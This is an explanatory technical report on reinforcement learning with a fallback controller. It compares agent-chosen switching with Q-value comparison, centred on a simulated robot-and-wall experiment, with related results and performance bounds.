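# Choosing at each step whether a learned policy or a fallback controller acts: agent-chosen switching and Q-value comparison

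## Two controllers for one system: the problem and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers often want to apply it to a system that already has a working controller, such as a robot arm with a hand-written routine or a delivery fleet that plans its routes by rule of thumb. They want better performance than the existing controller gives, but a neural network with random starting weights can't do the job at first, and letting it practise alone on real equipment is slow and can cause damage. Some researchers therefore keep both connected during training and use a rule to choose which one acts at each time step.

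Suppose a small robot has to cross a room to reach a target, a task similar to one simulated in *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024). The existing controller drives straight at the target with the largest steps it can make. Nothing does better in an empty room, but if a wall is in the way, the robot runs up to it and stays there because the controller has no procedure for going around. The learned policy is a neural network whose first moves are random, so at first it is useless even in the empty room. Unlike the controller, though, it can change with training.

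The *fallback controller* is the existing controller, which papers also call the baseline, reference, backup or expert policy. The *learned policy* is the network's way of choosing actions. At each step, the *switching rule* determines which of the two has *control authority*, meaning that its action is carried out.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The *state* describes the situation at one time step, here the positions of the robot, the target and the two ends of the wall. An *action* is the robot's next move. A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, so both controllers are policies. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that here is large for arriving and slightly negative for every step on the way. A reward is *sparse* if it comes only on success, with no credit for getting closer. Sparse rewards make early learning hard because a robot that moves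 at random may never reach the target, and then all its attempts score the same.

The *return* is the total reward over one attempt, or episode. Most work multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that is fifty steps away is worth about 60 now.

A *Q-value* attaches an expected return to a single action. In the notation of Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, it is

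$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

where the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and the policy π picks every action after that. The superscript is easy to overlook and matters a good deal. It names the *continuation policy*, the one that the Q-value assumes will act from the next step on. Suppose the robot stands at the middle of the wall and takes one step sideways. If the fallback controller acts from then on, the step was worthless, since the robot heads straight back into the wall. If a policy that can round the wall takes over, the same step was a good start. One state and one action have two very different Q-values, and this is part of why the switching rules behave differently in practice.

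Q-values have to be learned from experience. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, which uses two networks. The *critic* estimates Q-values. It trains on the Bellman equation,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows in the next state *s′*. The *actor* is the network that proposes the robot's moves, and its training pushes it towards moves that the critic scores higher. Every step goes into a *replay buffer* as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and training draws records from the buffer at random, so that long runs of nearly identical steps do not dominate.

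The replay buffer makes it practical to learn from two controllers at once, because it can also hold steps that the fallback controller took, and the critic can learn from them. Gassert and Althoff add that the record must contain the action the robot actually carried out, whichever controller proposed it.

*Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best on current evidence, and *exploration* means trying a different action to find out whether it is better. A robot that always uses its fallback controller because it has looked best so far will cross every empty room but never discover a way around a wall.

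### The problem and the two main rules

At each step the learned policy proposes an action $a^{L}$ and the fallback controller proposes $a^{F}$. The switching rule picks one, and the robot carries it out. The behaviour that results is the *combined policy*, $\pi^{C}$. The aim is to find the learned policy and the switching rule that together give the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi^{L},\;\pi^{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{C}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

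Gassert and Althoff leave the discount factor out here for simplicity, since their episodes have a fixed maximum length T.

The formula maximises the return of the combination. This return can be excellent even if the learned policy is very poor on open floor, as long as the fallback controller has control authority there. Deferring at every step is always an option, so the best combined policy has at least as high a return as the fallback controller alone, but training may not find that policy.

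Under *agent-chosen switching*, the decision is one more output of the network. Along with its move, the network produces a number *d* between 0 and 1, and a fixed threshold η settles the matter:

$$a=a^{L}\ \text{if}\ d>\eta,\ \text{otherwise}\ a^{F}$$

Reward trains *d* in the same way that it trains the move itself. *Q-value comparison* has no such extra output. The critic scores both proposals and the robot carries out the one with the higher score:

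$$a=a^{L}\ \text{if}\ Q(s,a^{L})>Q(s,a^{F}),\ \text{otherwise}\ a^{F}$$

Both rules can switch controllers at any step. The robot may drive straight under the fallback controller until it reaches the wall, go around the wall under the learned policy, and then return to the fallback controller. Jump-start reinforcement learning, an earlier method that Gassert and Althoff contrast with their own, switches only once per episode, from guide to learner, at a step scheduled in advance.

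### Switching and blending

Switching carries out one proposal whole and drops the other. Much of the literature on learning with an existing controller does something else, and adds or averages the two actions. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, write the general case as a weighted sum:

$$a=\lambda^{F}a^{F}+\lambda^{L}a^{L}$$

If $\lambda^{F}$ stays at 1, the fallback controller's action is applied in full and the learned policy adds a correction to it, which is called *residual reinforcement learning*. If the two weights sum to 1, the result is a weighted average that can range from pure fallback to pure learned policy.

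Bolychev and colleagues write their switching method as $(1-\alpha)\pi^{F}+\alpha\pi^{L}$, which can be misread as an average of the two controllers' actions. The formula averages their action probabilities, so the robot draws its action from one controller or the other and carries it out unaltered. If one controller chooses "go left" and the other "go right", the robot goes left on some occasions and right on others, whereas averaging the actions would make it go straight.

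Blending has the longer history. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces the learned correction back to feedback error learning, a technique from 1988. Two groups independently published the modern form in December 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. Their hand-engineered controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight and in 2 of 20 when they were misaligned. Adding a learned correction, trained for about three hours on the real arm, raised the success rate with misaligned blocks to 15 of 20. The arm had learned to nudge the blocks gently into place, which is very hard to program by hand.

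The case for blending is strongest in tasks like this one, where the fallback controller is nearly right everywhere and slightly wrong in the last centimetre. Neither proposal would do alone, and the sum does. Blending also gives a safe start. Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the correction network to zero, so that on the first day of training the robot behaves exactly as it did before. (Performance still dipped soon afterwards in their experiments, because an untrained critic misdirects the actor.)

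Silver and colleagues also tested a switching method they call Expert Explore, in which the fallback controller acts on a random share of the training steps, solely to help the learner explore. On a simple pushing task, this did almost as well as the residual method. In a harder task, a simulated robot with noisy sensors had to drag a block with a hook. The fallback controller succeeded about 15 per cent of the time and the residual method reached about 80 per cent, but Expert Explore was still near zero after five million simulator steps. This suggests that a poorly designed switching rule can lose the benefit of a useful controller. It doesn't show that switching fails in general, because Expert Explore chooses between the learner and the fallback controller at random, regardless of the state.

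The main drawback of blending is that it keeps the system's behaviour close to the fallback's. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained corrections on a real two-armed humanoid robot and raised its success from 14 to 64 per cent on picking up a woolly ball and from 23 to 64 per cent on passing a package between its hands. They report that the method's main limitation is that it cannot discover strategies fundamentally different from those of the underlying policy. The robot at the wall has this problem, because the fallback controller keeps pushing forward at full strength and a small correction changes the push without cancelling it. Cramer and colleagues note that a feedback controller may also treat the learned correction as a disturbance and counteract it.

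Averages with fixed weights have a similar limitation. On a simulated racing task, Cramer and colleagues found that giving the learned policy a larger fixed weight made the car faster but also made it leave the track more often. An even split kept accidents low, but performance was well below what the learned policy could reach by itself.

Averaging the commands of two controllers can cause a collision even when each command is safe. If one controller steers left of a pillar and the other steers right, the average runs into the pillar. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes this point in theory for systems that blend a human operator's commands with a robot's. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports such collisions in simulation, even with a nearly optimal human at the controls. They happen because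 the set of safe commands has a hole in it, and a straight line between two safe commands can cross the hole. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) keep the blend but then apply a filter that pushes unsafe commands back towards the safe set. Switching does not create this hazard within a step, because the robot only carries out an action that one of the controllers proposed.

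Switching can fail over many steps, because steering left, then right, then left again also leads into the pillar. *SAC-MoE* (D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) trained two driving policies separately, one for each of two ways a simulated vehicle can handle, and then switched between them with perfect information about which kind of handling applied. Switching earned less reward than using one of the two policies alone. In the worst case, the vehicle got trapped at a boundary, flipping between policies with conflicting plans. Those policies had never trained together. In the systems this report covers, the learned policy usually trains as part of the combined system and can adapt to the other controller, which should help but may not prevent the problem.

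The two approaches also combine. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, multiply the learned correction by a gate that is either 0 or 1:

$$a=a^{F}+g\,r,\qquad g\in\{0,1\}$$

When the gate is at 0, the robot carries out the fallback action exactly. When it is at 1, the robot blends that action with the learned policy's. Across three precision tasks on a real robot, with twelve trials each, average success rose from 33 to 75 per cent. During training, the gate was at 1 for only 8.5 per cent of time steps on one task and 21.3 per cent on another. A second controller may provide much of its benefit in a small part of the task, in which case deciding when to use it matters as much as choosing the action.

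### How to judge a switching rule

A switching rule affects exploration. A fallback controller takes the robot to places that random moves would almost never reach, such as near the target, so the replay buffer gets some successes even when reward is sparse. But the controller can also narrow the range of the robot's experience. If it acts at every step, the buffer fills with straight-line paths and contains no route around any wall.

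Reliance on the fallback is easier to measure. The *fallback share* is the fraction of steps on which the fallback controller acts. In the obstacle task, successful combined policies under both rules left more than 90 per cent of steps to the fallback controller and still outperformed it. But a high share also occurs in *collapse to the fallback*, in which the agent almost always defers and stops improving. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking whether the combination earns a higher return than the fallback controller does alone.

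That leaves final performance, which researchers measure as return or success rate. Beating the fallback controller shows that learning added something, and beating a network trained from scratch shows that the fallback controller helped. Neither result shows that the switching rule was responsible, because another way of using the same controller might have done as well. On physical equipment, behavior during training also matters, so Cramer and colleagues report how often the car left the track during training as well as its final speed.

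### Keeping the fallback or discarding it

Some systems still contain the fallback controller when training ends. Gassert and Althoff keep theirs because they trained the combination of policy and controller to earn high reward. Residual methods need the fallback controller because the learned policy only outputs a correction to its action. Bolychev and colleagues instead use a rule that gives the learned policy a growing share of the steps until the fallback controller never acts, so the final system is the learned network alone.

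Keeping the fallback controller means running and maintaining two controllers for as long as the machine is in service, which is awkward if the fallback is a slow planner and worse if it is a person. But the learned policy then only has to be good where the fallback is poor. If the fallback is discarded, the learned policy must also handle the open floor, where it may have had little practice. A fallback share of 90 per cent at the end of training is acceptable in a system that keeps its fallback controller, but a warning sign in one that is about to lose it. Bolychev and colleagues accept that removing the fallback may reduce performance. Under stated assumptions, they prove a lower bound on how often the learned policy reaches the goal on its own.

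## Shadow mode: both rules tested on the same task

Gassert and Althoff tested both rules on one simulated task, with the same fallback controller and learning algorithm. When the reward was sparse, the agent trained with agent-chosen switching ended up leaving control to the fallback unless they added a penalty to its training. With Q-value comparison, the agent learned without the penalty. The experiment is small, and it supports some parts of this contrast much better than others.

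### From background training to switching

The paper calls its approach *shadow mode*. Engineers usually use the phrase for a new controller that runs beside the old one and computes actions without carrying them out. Gassert's August 2023 advertisement for a student thesis, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Shadow Mode* (Technical University of Munich, 2023), describes a similar idea. In the proposed setup, a person drives a car while a learning agent trains in the background. The agent steers a simulated car, using the real car's measurements, such as the distances to other vehicles, as the simulated car's observations. A decision algorithm then determines at each time step whether the agent or the existing driver controls the real vehicle.

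The version in the 2024 paper is simpler because both controllers propose actions for the same robot. The abstract still includes two expectations from the earlier plan: that *regret* (the reward lost by not acting as well as possible) will be low during training, and that the agent will take over in more and more states as it improves, leaving the rest to the existing controller.

### The task

The robot moves on a plane of 10 by 10 units, and 95 per cent of scenarios contain an obstacle, the wall from the earlier example. The robot receives 500 for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step. The episode ends if it hasn't arrived after 100 steps. Arriving on the twentieth step gives a return of about 480, while standing at the wall until the step limit gives −100.

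With these numbers, the return depends almost entirely on how often the robot arrives. If a combined policy turned one failure in every ten episodes into a twenty-step success, the average return would rise by 58. Shortening every successful path by two steps would add at most 2. Nothing beats the fallback controller on open floor, so improvement is possible only near walls, and a good solution to this task should have a high fallback share.

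Unfortunately, Gassert and Althoff don't state in their text how often the fallback controller succeeds by itself, which is the natural figure to compare every other result with. The controller can't fail in the 5 per cent of scenarios without an obstacle, and it also succeeds whenever the wall stands to one side of its path.

They chose Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) as the learning algorithm. It is an actor-critic method from 2015 and one of the earliest in deep reinforcement learning for actions that vary continuously, such as the direction and length of a step. The actor outputs one definite move for each state, and random noise is added to that move for exploration. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) explain in *The problem with DDPG* that the policy that gathers the data may differ from the actor in training. Shadow mode depends on this property because the fallback controller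 gathers much of the data.

Training episodes begin with a random number of steps under fallback control, and then the switching rule starts to operate. The learned policy may therefore get its first chance to act in the open, against the wall, or a step or two from the target, where even a poor move might earn the 500. Unlike the guide in jump-start reinforcement learning, the fallback controller can regain control at any later step.

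### How each rule works during training

Under agent-chosen switching, the actor outputs the decision *d* as well as the move, so the critic has to estimate the return from the two together. Training shifts both the move and the decision towards higher estimates.

In an example where the threshold η is 0.5, the robot is in front of the wall and the network proposes a step to the left with *d* = 0.3. The fallback controller acts instead, and the robot pushes at the wall and receives a reward of −1. With *d* = 0.7, the robot would have gone left, which also gives a reward of −1 but may help it get past the wall. The rule doesn't directly test which proposal is better, so the network has to learn from reward alone that a high *d* is useful near walls, while also learning a move worth making there.

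The optional penalty depends on how far the learned policy's proposal lies from the fallback's:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\cdot\operatorname{dist}(a^{L},a^{F})$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 removes it. The penalty pulls the network's moves towards the fallback controller's, so that the learned policy has passable moves before it has good ones. In front of a wall, this pull is in the wrong direction because the fallback's move gets the robot stuck. The learned policy is supposed to act differently there, so the reward for arriving has to outweigh the penalty.

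Q-value comparison needs neither η nor λ, but the replay buffer must record the executed action. Suppose the network proposes a step to the left, the fallback controller proposes a step forward, and the forward step is executed because its Q-value is higher. If the buffer recorded "left", the critic would learn that stepping left leaves the robot pressed against the wall, which would make its next comparison less reliable. When the buffer records the executed action, every fallback step gives the critic more data about moves in that part of the room, and the actor can learn from the critic even during long stretches when its own proposals are rejected.

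### Results

Gassert and Althoff trained with five random seeds. A seed fixes the network's starting weights and the random events in training, so five seeds give five separate attempts.

Plain DDPG, which has no fallback controller to call on, failed to learn the task. The versions with a switching rule divided as follows.

| Switching rule | Reward | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-chosen | Sparse | None | Collapse to the fallback |
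| Agent-chosen | Dense | None | Learns |
| Agent-chosen | Sparse | λ = 2 | Learns |
| Q-value comparison | Sparse | None | Learns, with slightly lower final performance |

A dense reward gives credit along the way as well as on arrival. The first three rows show that the decision output can be trained but needs more guidance than a sparse reward provides. An engineer can supply that guidance through the reward or through the fallback controller's actions. Using the controller's actions is often easier, because designing a good dense reward takes some knowledge of what progress looks like. Distance to the target, the obvious measure here, is misleading at a wall because going around may mean moving away from the target first.

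After this collapse, the robot always defers to the fallback controller and performs exactly as well as it did without the neural network, so the training has brought no improvement. The result falls short of the aim stated in 2023, to "always ensure" better performance than either controller gives alone, and neither rule contains a mechanism that could ensure this.

The last two rows give the most direct comparison available between the rules. Q-value comparison gave the learned policy more steps early in training and finished slightly below agent-chosen switching with the penalty. The early difference likely arises because an untrained critic's Q-values don't reliably favor the fallback's action, so the learned policy's action often scores higher by chance. In a simulation this does no harm and may even help, because the buffer fills with a greater variety of actions. On a real machine,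 those early actions could cause damage, since they come from a network that has barely begun to learn. Someone who adopted shadow mode to protect expensive equipment might therefore prefer agent-chosen switching, which starts more cautiously, even though it requires tuning λ.

In both versions the fallback controller acted on more than 90 per cent of steps, so the learned policy would act on fewer than three steps of a thirty-step path. This is plausible, because the robot only has to clear the end of a wall before driving straight works again. The task didn't require the learned policy to take over any more steps, which limits what the experiment can show about the abstract's description of an agent that takes over more and more of the work.

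A share counted in steps is also an awkward measure when episodes differ in length. For example, if the robot arrives after 20 steps in half of its episodes, with four of those steps under the learned policy, and is stuck under the fallback controller for the full 100 steps in the other half, the fallback share is about 97 per cent over all steps but 80 per cent in the successful episodes. Counts taken during training also include the random opening stretch, which belongs to the fallback controller whatever the switching rule would have chosen. A breakdown by place would be more informative than the overall share, because it would show whether the learned policy acts near walls or only at scattered points.

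### What the comparison can support

Beating plain DDPG is a low bar, because DDPG can fail even on a toy problem. In one such problem, from Matheron and colleagues, the agent moves along a line, and any step to the left of its starting point, however small, earns the reward and ends the episode. Over 10,000 seeds, DDPG with its usual noise solved this in only 94 per cent of runs. When the noise instead replaced one action in ten with a random one, about 1 per cent of runs still went unsolved.

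In every failed run, the actor had drifted to a policy of always moving right before it found any reward. The critic then learned the value of each action assuming the agent keeps moving right afterwards, which is zero unless the action collects the reward immediately. DDPG improves the actor by following the slope of the critic's estimates. Those estimates were flat around the actor's chosen action, so the actor's policy didn't change even as rewarded steps kept arriving in the buffer. Matheron and colleagues proved, under idealised conditions, that the actor can get stuck this way in any deterministic task with a sparse reward. The penalty of 1 per step in the shadow-mode task doesn't obviously prevent this. The total penalty depends only on how many steps the robot takes, so the estimates are still flat wherever a small change in the action leaves that number unchanged.

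Plain DDPG's failure in a room with walls is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence about switching. A stronger baseline would be DDPG with the fallback controller's experience in its replay buffer and no switching rule, or DDPG with the fallback acting on a random share of training steps, as in the Expert Explore method of Silver and colleagues. If either learned the task, the data would explain most of the success, and the switching rule would matter mainly for keeping the machine productive while the policy learns.

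The toy problem also bears on why the random opening stretch might matter. When DDPG found the reward within its first 50 steps, it solved the problem every time. When it had found none after 1,600 steps, it succeeded in 87 per cent of runs. When Matheron and colleagues let an optimal policy gather all the data from the 20,000th step onwards, the runs that were already stuck remained stuck. In shadow mode the fallback controller can bring the robot to the target in the first episodes, and these early successes may help learning more than the same number later. Delaying the fallback's help would be an easy way to test this, and the result would matter to anyone planning to add a fallback controller to a learner that is already failing.

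Five runs, each with a different random seed, was ordinary practice in the field, but there is good evidence that this is too few for close comparisons. The standard demonstration is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which reports ten runs of a single algorithm with identical settings on a simulated running task. When the runs were split into two groups of five, their average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test put the probability of a chance difference at 0.0016. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) discusses the same result and recommends more seeds. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparing average scores from five runs on a set of Atari games makes a change that does nothing look like an improvement more than half the time. *Position* (2024) reports that identifying the best algorithm reliably takes hundreds or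 even thousands of seeds in some cases.

These warnings matter more for some results than for others. If all five runs of one version learned and all five runs of another collapsed, chance alone would produce that split in only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, which is under 1 per cent. So the finding that agent-chosen switching has trouble with a sparse reward deserves some confidence, at least for this task. The slightly lower final performance of Q-value comparison is almost no evidence of a real difference, because two groups of five runs with the same setup can differ that much by chance. Gassert and Althoff also present the performance results mostly as curves, without a table of final success rates that would let a reader work out the uncertainty.

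Five runs are also too few to show that a remedy is dependable. If agent-chosen switching with the penalty still collapsed in one run out of five on average, a set of five runs would show no collapse about a third of the time, so five clean runs wouldn't rule out that risk. In simulation, an occasional collapse means restarting the run. On a physical system, where a training run can take weeks, a one-in-five risk of collapse would be a serious argument against the method.

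The penalty creates a different problem, because only agent-chosen switching uses it and its strength, λ, is tuned. The version that finished slightly ahead had λ = 2. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns against a related practice, in which researchers report a new method's results on the seeds they used to tune it but run rival methods on fresh ones, so the advantage partly reflects the tuning. Besides steadying the decision output, the penalty gives the actor the fallback's moves to imitate, which could help a learner under any switching rule. With the same penalty, Q-value comparison might have finished level or ahead, or the pull towards the wall might have made it worse.

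The comparison is cleaner without the penalty. Both rules then had the same task and reward, with no extra help, and only the agent using Q-value comparison learned. This is the strongest result in the paper, but it concerns how much support each rule needs in training. It gives little evidence about which rule produces the better controller once training has worked.

The text doesn't give the threshold η, the length of training or the network settings, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose them. The choice of η could matter a good deal for the collapse, and some of what looks like a property of agent-chosen switching may come from the one threshold used. With η at 0.5 and an untrained output spread evenly around the middle of its range, the learned policy would act on about half of the steps at the start. With η at 0.9, the fallback controller would act nearly all the time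 from the first day, and there would be few chances to see whether the learned policy could do better.

The task is a toy problem. The fallback controller works perfectly on open floor and fails behind a wall, so the room divides clearly into places where it should act and places where it shouldn't. Real controllers tend to be somewhat worse than ideal over a wide range of conditions, so a switching rule has no such clear boundary to find. The robot also observes the exact positions of the target and the wall. The test would be much harder if measurements were noisy and the two proposed actions had nearly equal Q-values, or if switching controllers mid-movement itself hurt performance.

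### Follow-up work

Nobody appears to have published a replication, and the same authors have not published a sequel. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) page *Research Group Matthias Althoff* still listed the paper as a preprint in June 2026 and included no later work on shadow mode. Gassert's other 2024 paper on that page is about action masking, which restricts a learner to relevant actions.

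The thesis advertisements from 2023 proposed two extensions that would have addressed weaknesses in the method. In the model-based project, the agent would also learn to predict how the system behaves, and the uncertainty of its predictions would help determine when it takes control. Neither of the two rules in the paper does this, and a Q-value comparison ignores how uncertain each estimate is. The other advertisement, Technical University of Munich's *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Shadow Mode* (2023), proposed a safety layer that would block unsafe actions while still giving the learner useful feedback. Both projects were to use driving simulations. No results from either seem to be public.

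The group still had some interest in the subject in March 2025, when it posted a student project notice, Technical University of Munich's *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Baseline Controllers* (2025). The notice cites the shadow-mode paper and invites students to combine reinforcement learning with conventional control for industrial systems, in collaboration with Siemens. The contact is Olivia Garland, a doctoral candidate whom Althoff supervises. Her staff page, Technical University of Munich's *Olivia Garland*, lists reinforcement learning that takes account of uncertainty among her research topics. One possible direction in the notice is to evaluate existing learning methods in industrial simulations, which could include a proper test of shadow mode on a task other than the one with a robot and a wall.

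The nearest later work comes from another group, Bolychev and colleagues, who took residual reinforcement learning as the closest comparison for their scheduled handover.

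## What each rule estimates, and why the two part in practice

If every estimate were exact, agent-chosen switching and Q-value comparison would choose the same controller in every state. In practice, a network learns the estimates from limited data. Its errors tend to bias Q-value comparison towards the learned policy, but they can make agent-chosen switching settle on the fallback controller and stay there. Gassert and Althoff don't analyse this difference mathematically, and no published source seems to compare the two rules in this way. Steps of the argument without a named source are new derivations from the definitions.

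### Deferring as an action

Under agent-chosen switching the agent has one option beyond its ordinary moves, which is to let the fallback controller act. Call that option D. If the agent picks D in state *s*, the robot carries out $a^{F}$, so the reward and the next state are the ones that $a^{F}$ produces. Let the same policy π act from the next step on. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,D)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a^{F})+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]=Q^{\pi}(s,a^{F})$$

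where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected return from the next state onwards under π. Deferring has exactly the value of the fallback's action. An agent that chooses correctly between acting and deferring therefore acts when $Q(s,a^{L})$ exceeds $Q(s,a^{F})$, which is the test in Q-value comparison.

A small difference remains if the fallback controller's actions vary at random. The value of D is then an average over the actions the fallback might take. Q-value comparison scores the specific action the fallback proposes at this step, so it can reject an unusually bad one.

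Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, prove a version of the equality. They give the agent a "lazy" action that leaves the step to a default policy, and they charge the agent an amount *c* for every step on which it acts itself. The value of the lazy action comes out as the average Q-value of the default policy's action, with the charge for that step removed. The agent should then act only where

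$$\max_{a}Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{F}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]>c$$

When *c* is zero, this is Q-value comparison, except that it uses the best available action instead of the actor's proposal. Jacq and colleagues also find the value of *c* at or above which the best policy is to defer everywhere. It is the largest value, over all states, of the left-hand side computed from the default policy's own Q-values. An agent that always defers may therefore be responding correctly to a penalty on control that is too high. Shadow mode without its penalty did not discourage control, and policies better than the fallback existed, so the collapse there was a failure of learning.

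The same comparison applies in medicine, where software and a clinician may recommend different treatments. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares deferring to the clinician now with deferring one step later. After that step, both options continue with the same mixture of software and clinician. The method works backwards from the last step, so it already has estimates of later decisions when it reaches an earlier one. It also subtracts a fixed penalty for using the clinician's time.

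Both rules for the robot estimate the same kind of quantity, namely how much the choice at one step changes the outcome. This difference is hard to detect for a robot at a wall because a one-step delay usually wastes only a single move, whereas the same delay can do a patient irreversible harm.

### The policy that acts next

The equality holds only if both sides use the same continuation policy. The resulting choice is useful only if that policy resembles the one that will actually act.

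Suppose an episode of the shadow-mode task begins with the robot against the wall. Three sideways steps take it past the end of the wall, and five more under the fallback controller take it to the target. The reward is -1 for each of the first seven steps and 500 for the eighth, so the return is 493. Suppose also that the learned policy can get around the wall but keeps missing the target when it continues alone. This weakness is realistic because in Gassert and Althoff's experiments, plain DDPG with a dense reward moved towards the target but failed to stop precisely on it.

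The value of the first step now depends on who acts afterwards. These are the returns without discounting:

| Who acts after the first step | First step sideways | First step forward, into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller alone | −100 | −100 |
| Learned policy alone | −100 | −100 |
| Combined policy | 493 | 492 |

The sideways step scores −100, the same as staying stuck, whether the critic estimates the return from letting the learned policy drive alone afterwards or from letting the fallback controller take over for good. Gassert and Althoff's version of the rule gives ties to the fallback, so the robot keeps pushing at the wall.

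The combined policy gives the right ranking, but only by a single point before discounting, because pushing forward once wastes one step and the robot can still go around afterwards. With γ at 0.99, the values are about 459 for the sideways step and 454 for the forward step. If the critic's estimate is 3 points too low for the sideways step and 3 points too high for the forward step, the ranking reverses. The forward step leaves the robot where it was, so the same error recurs at the next step, and the robot stays at the wall until the episode ends. It then loses 593 points because of an error of less than 1 per cent in each estimate.

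Neither controller in this example can finish the job alone, but together they do it easily. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives a similar case, in which two existing policies earn the same mediocre return but switching between them is optimal. A rule that compares how well each controller would do if it kept control to the end can't find such a solution.

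The standard training method supplies the right continuation for one rule and not for the other. DDPG trains its critic towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi^{L}(s')\big)$$

which, as Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, set out, takes the next action from the actor itself. Under agent-chosen switching the actor's output includes the decision *d*. If *d* falls below the threshold at the next step, the fallback controller acts, and the critic learns the value of that. The continuation is the combined policy without any change to the algorithm.

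Under Q-value comparison, the actor outputs only a move, so the unmodified target is calculated as if the learned policy acts alone from the next step on. To evaluate the combined policy, a designer has to change the target, for instance by using the higher-scoring of the two next actions, as *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) does.

Gassert and Althoff define the Q-value with the optimal policy as its continuation, but they don't say whether they changed DDPG's target. Their trained critic can't have been badly wrong everywhere, because it favours the learned policy mainly behind the wall when they plot its preference at every robot position for one layout of wall and target. One possible reason is that the learned policy became good enough to finish the journey alone, which would make its continuation nearly as good as the combined one, but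 a single map isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

In *Learning with Training Wheels*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018) use two estimates in one algorithm. The one that trains the actor assumes that the learned policy acts alone from then on, and the one that decides who acts assumes that switching continues. The first assumption suits their aim of eventually removing the simple controller, since the learned policy will then have to act alone.

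### What the fallback's own values guarantee

An advantage of using the fallback controller as the continuation policy is safety. If the critic's estimates equal $Q^{F}$, the exact values under fallback control, and the robot always carries out the higher-scoring proposal, the combined policy does at least as well as the fallback controller from every state.

If the comparison chooses the first action and the fallback controller chooses all the rest, the return can't be lower than under the fallback alone, because the comparison replaces the fallback's action only when the replacement has a higher value. If the comparison also chooses the second action, the same reasoning applies from the second state, and so on through the episode.

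The performance difference lemma turns this into an equation. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the discounted form and credits it to Kakade and Langford. For a fallback controller with one definite action per state, it reads

$$V^{C}(s_0)-V^{F}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{C}}\big[Q^{F}(s,a^{C})-Q^{F}(s,a^{F})\big]$$

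Here $a^{C}$ is the action the robot carries out, and $d^{C}$ describes how often the combined policy visits each state, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. The expression in brackets is zero when the fallback controller acts and positive when the learned policy does. Cheng and colleagues prove the matching result for fixed-length tasks.

A trained critic has errors. Let each estimate be wrong by at most *e*. The learned policy gets control when its estimated value is higher, but the critic may have overrated its action by *e* and underrated the fallback's by *e*. The true value of the chosen action can therefore be lower by as much as 2*e*. Over all discounted steps, the combined policy can fall short of the fallback controller by at most

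$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for a more general rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of several policies. If the Q-values are exact, this rule does at least as well as each of those policies.

With *e* at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the possible loss is 1/0.01, or 100 points. Returns in the shadow-mode task run from −100 to almost 500, so an error of 0.5 would be very good there, yet the guarantee would still be weak. It is weak because the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for the same mistake at every step.

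The robot at the wall shows that such repetition can happen. The inequality also holds when the critic approximates the values of the best combined policy, with the loss measured against that policy instead of the fallback. In the example with γ at 0.99, the gap between the sideways and forward steps is 5.6 points, so an error of 2.8 in each estimate is enough to close it. The bound on the loss is then about 559. With no step limit, a robot that pushes at the wall forever has a discounted return of −100, compared with 459 for the best combined policy, so it loses the full 559 points.

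A margin lowers the risk. Suppose the learned policy gets control only when its estimate beats the fallback's by more than *m*. Each step under the learned policy can then lose at most 2*e* − *m*, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{2e-m}{1-\gamma}$$

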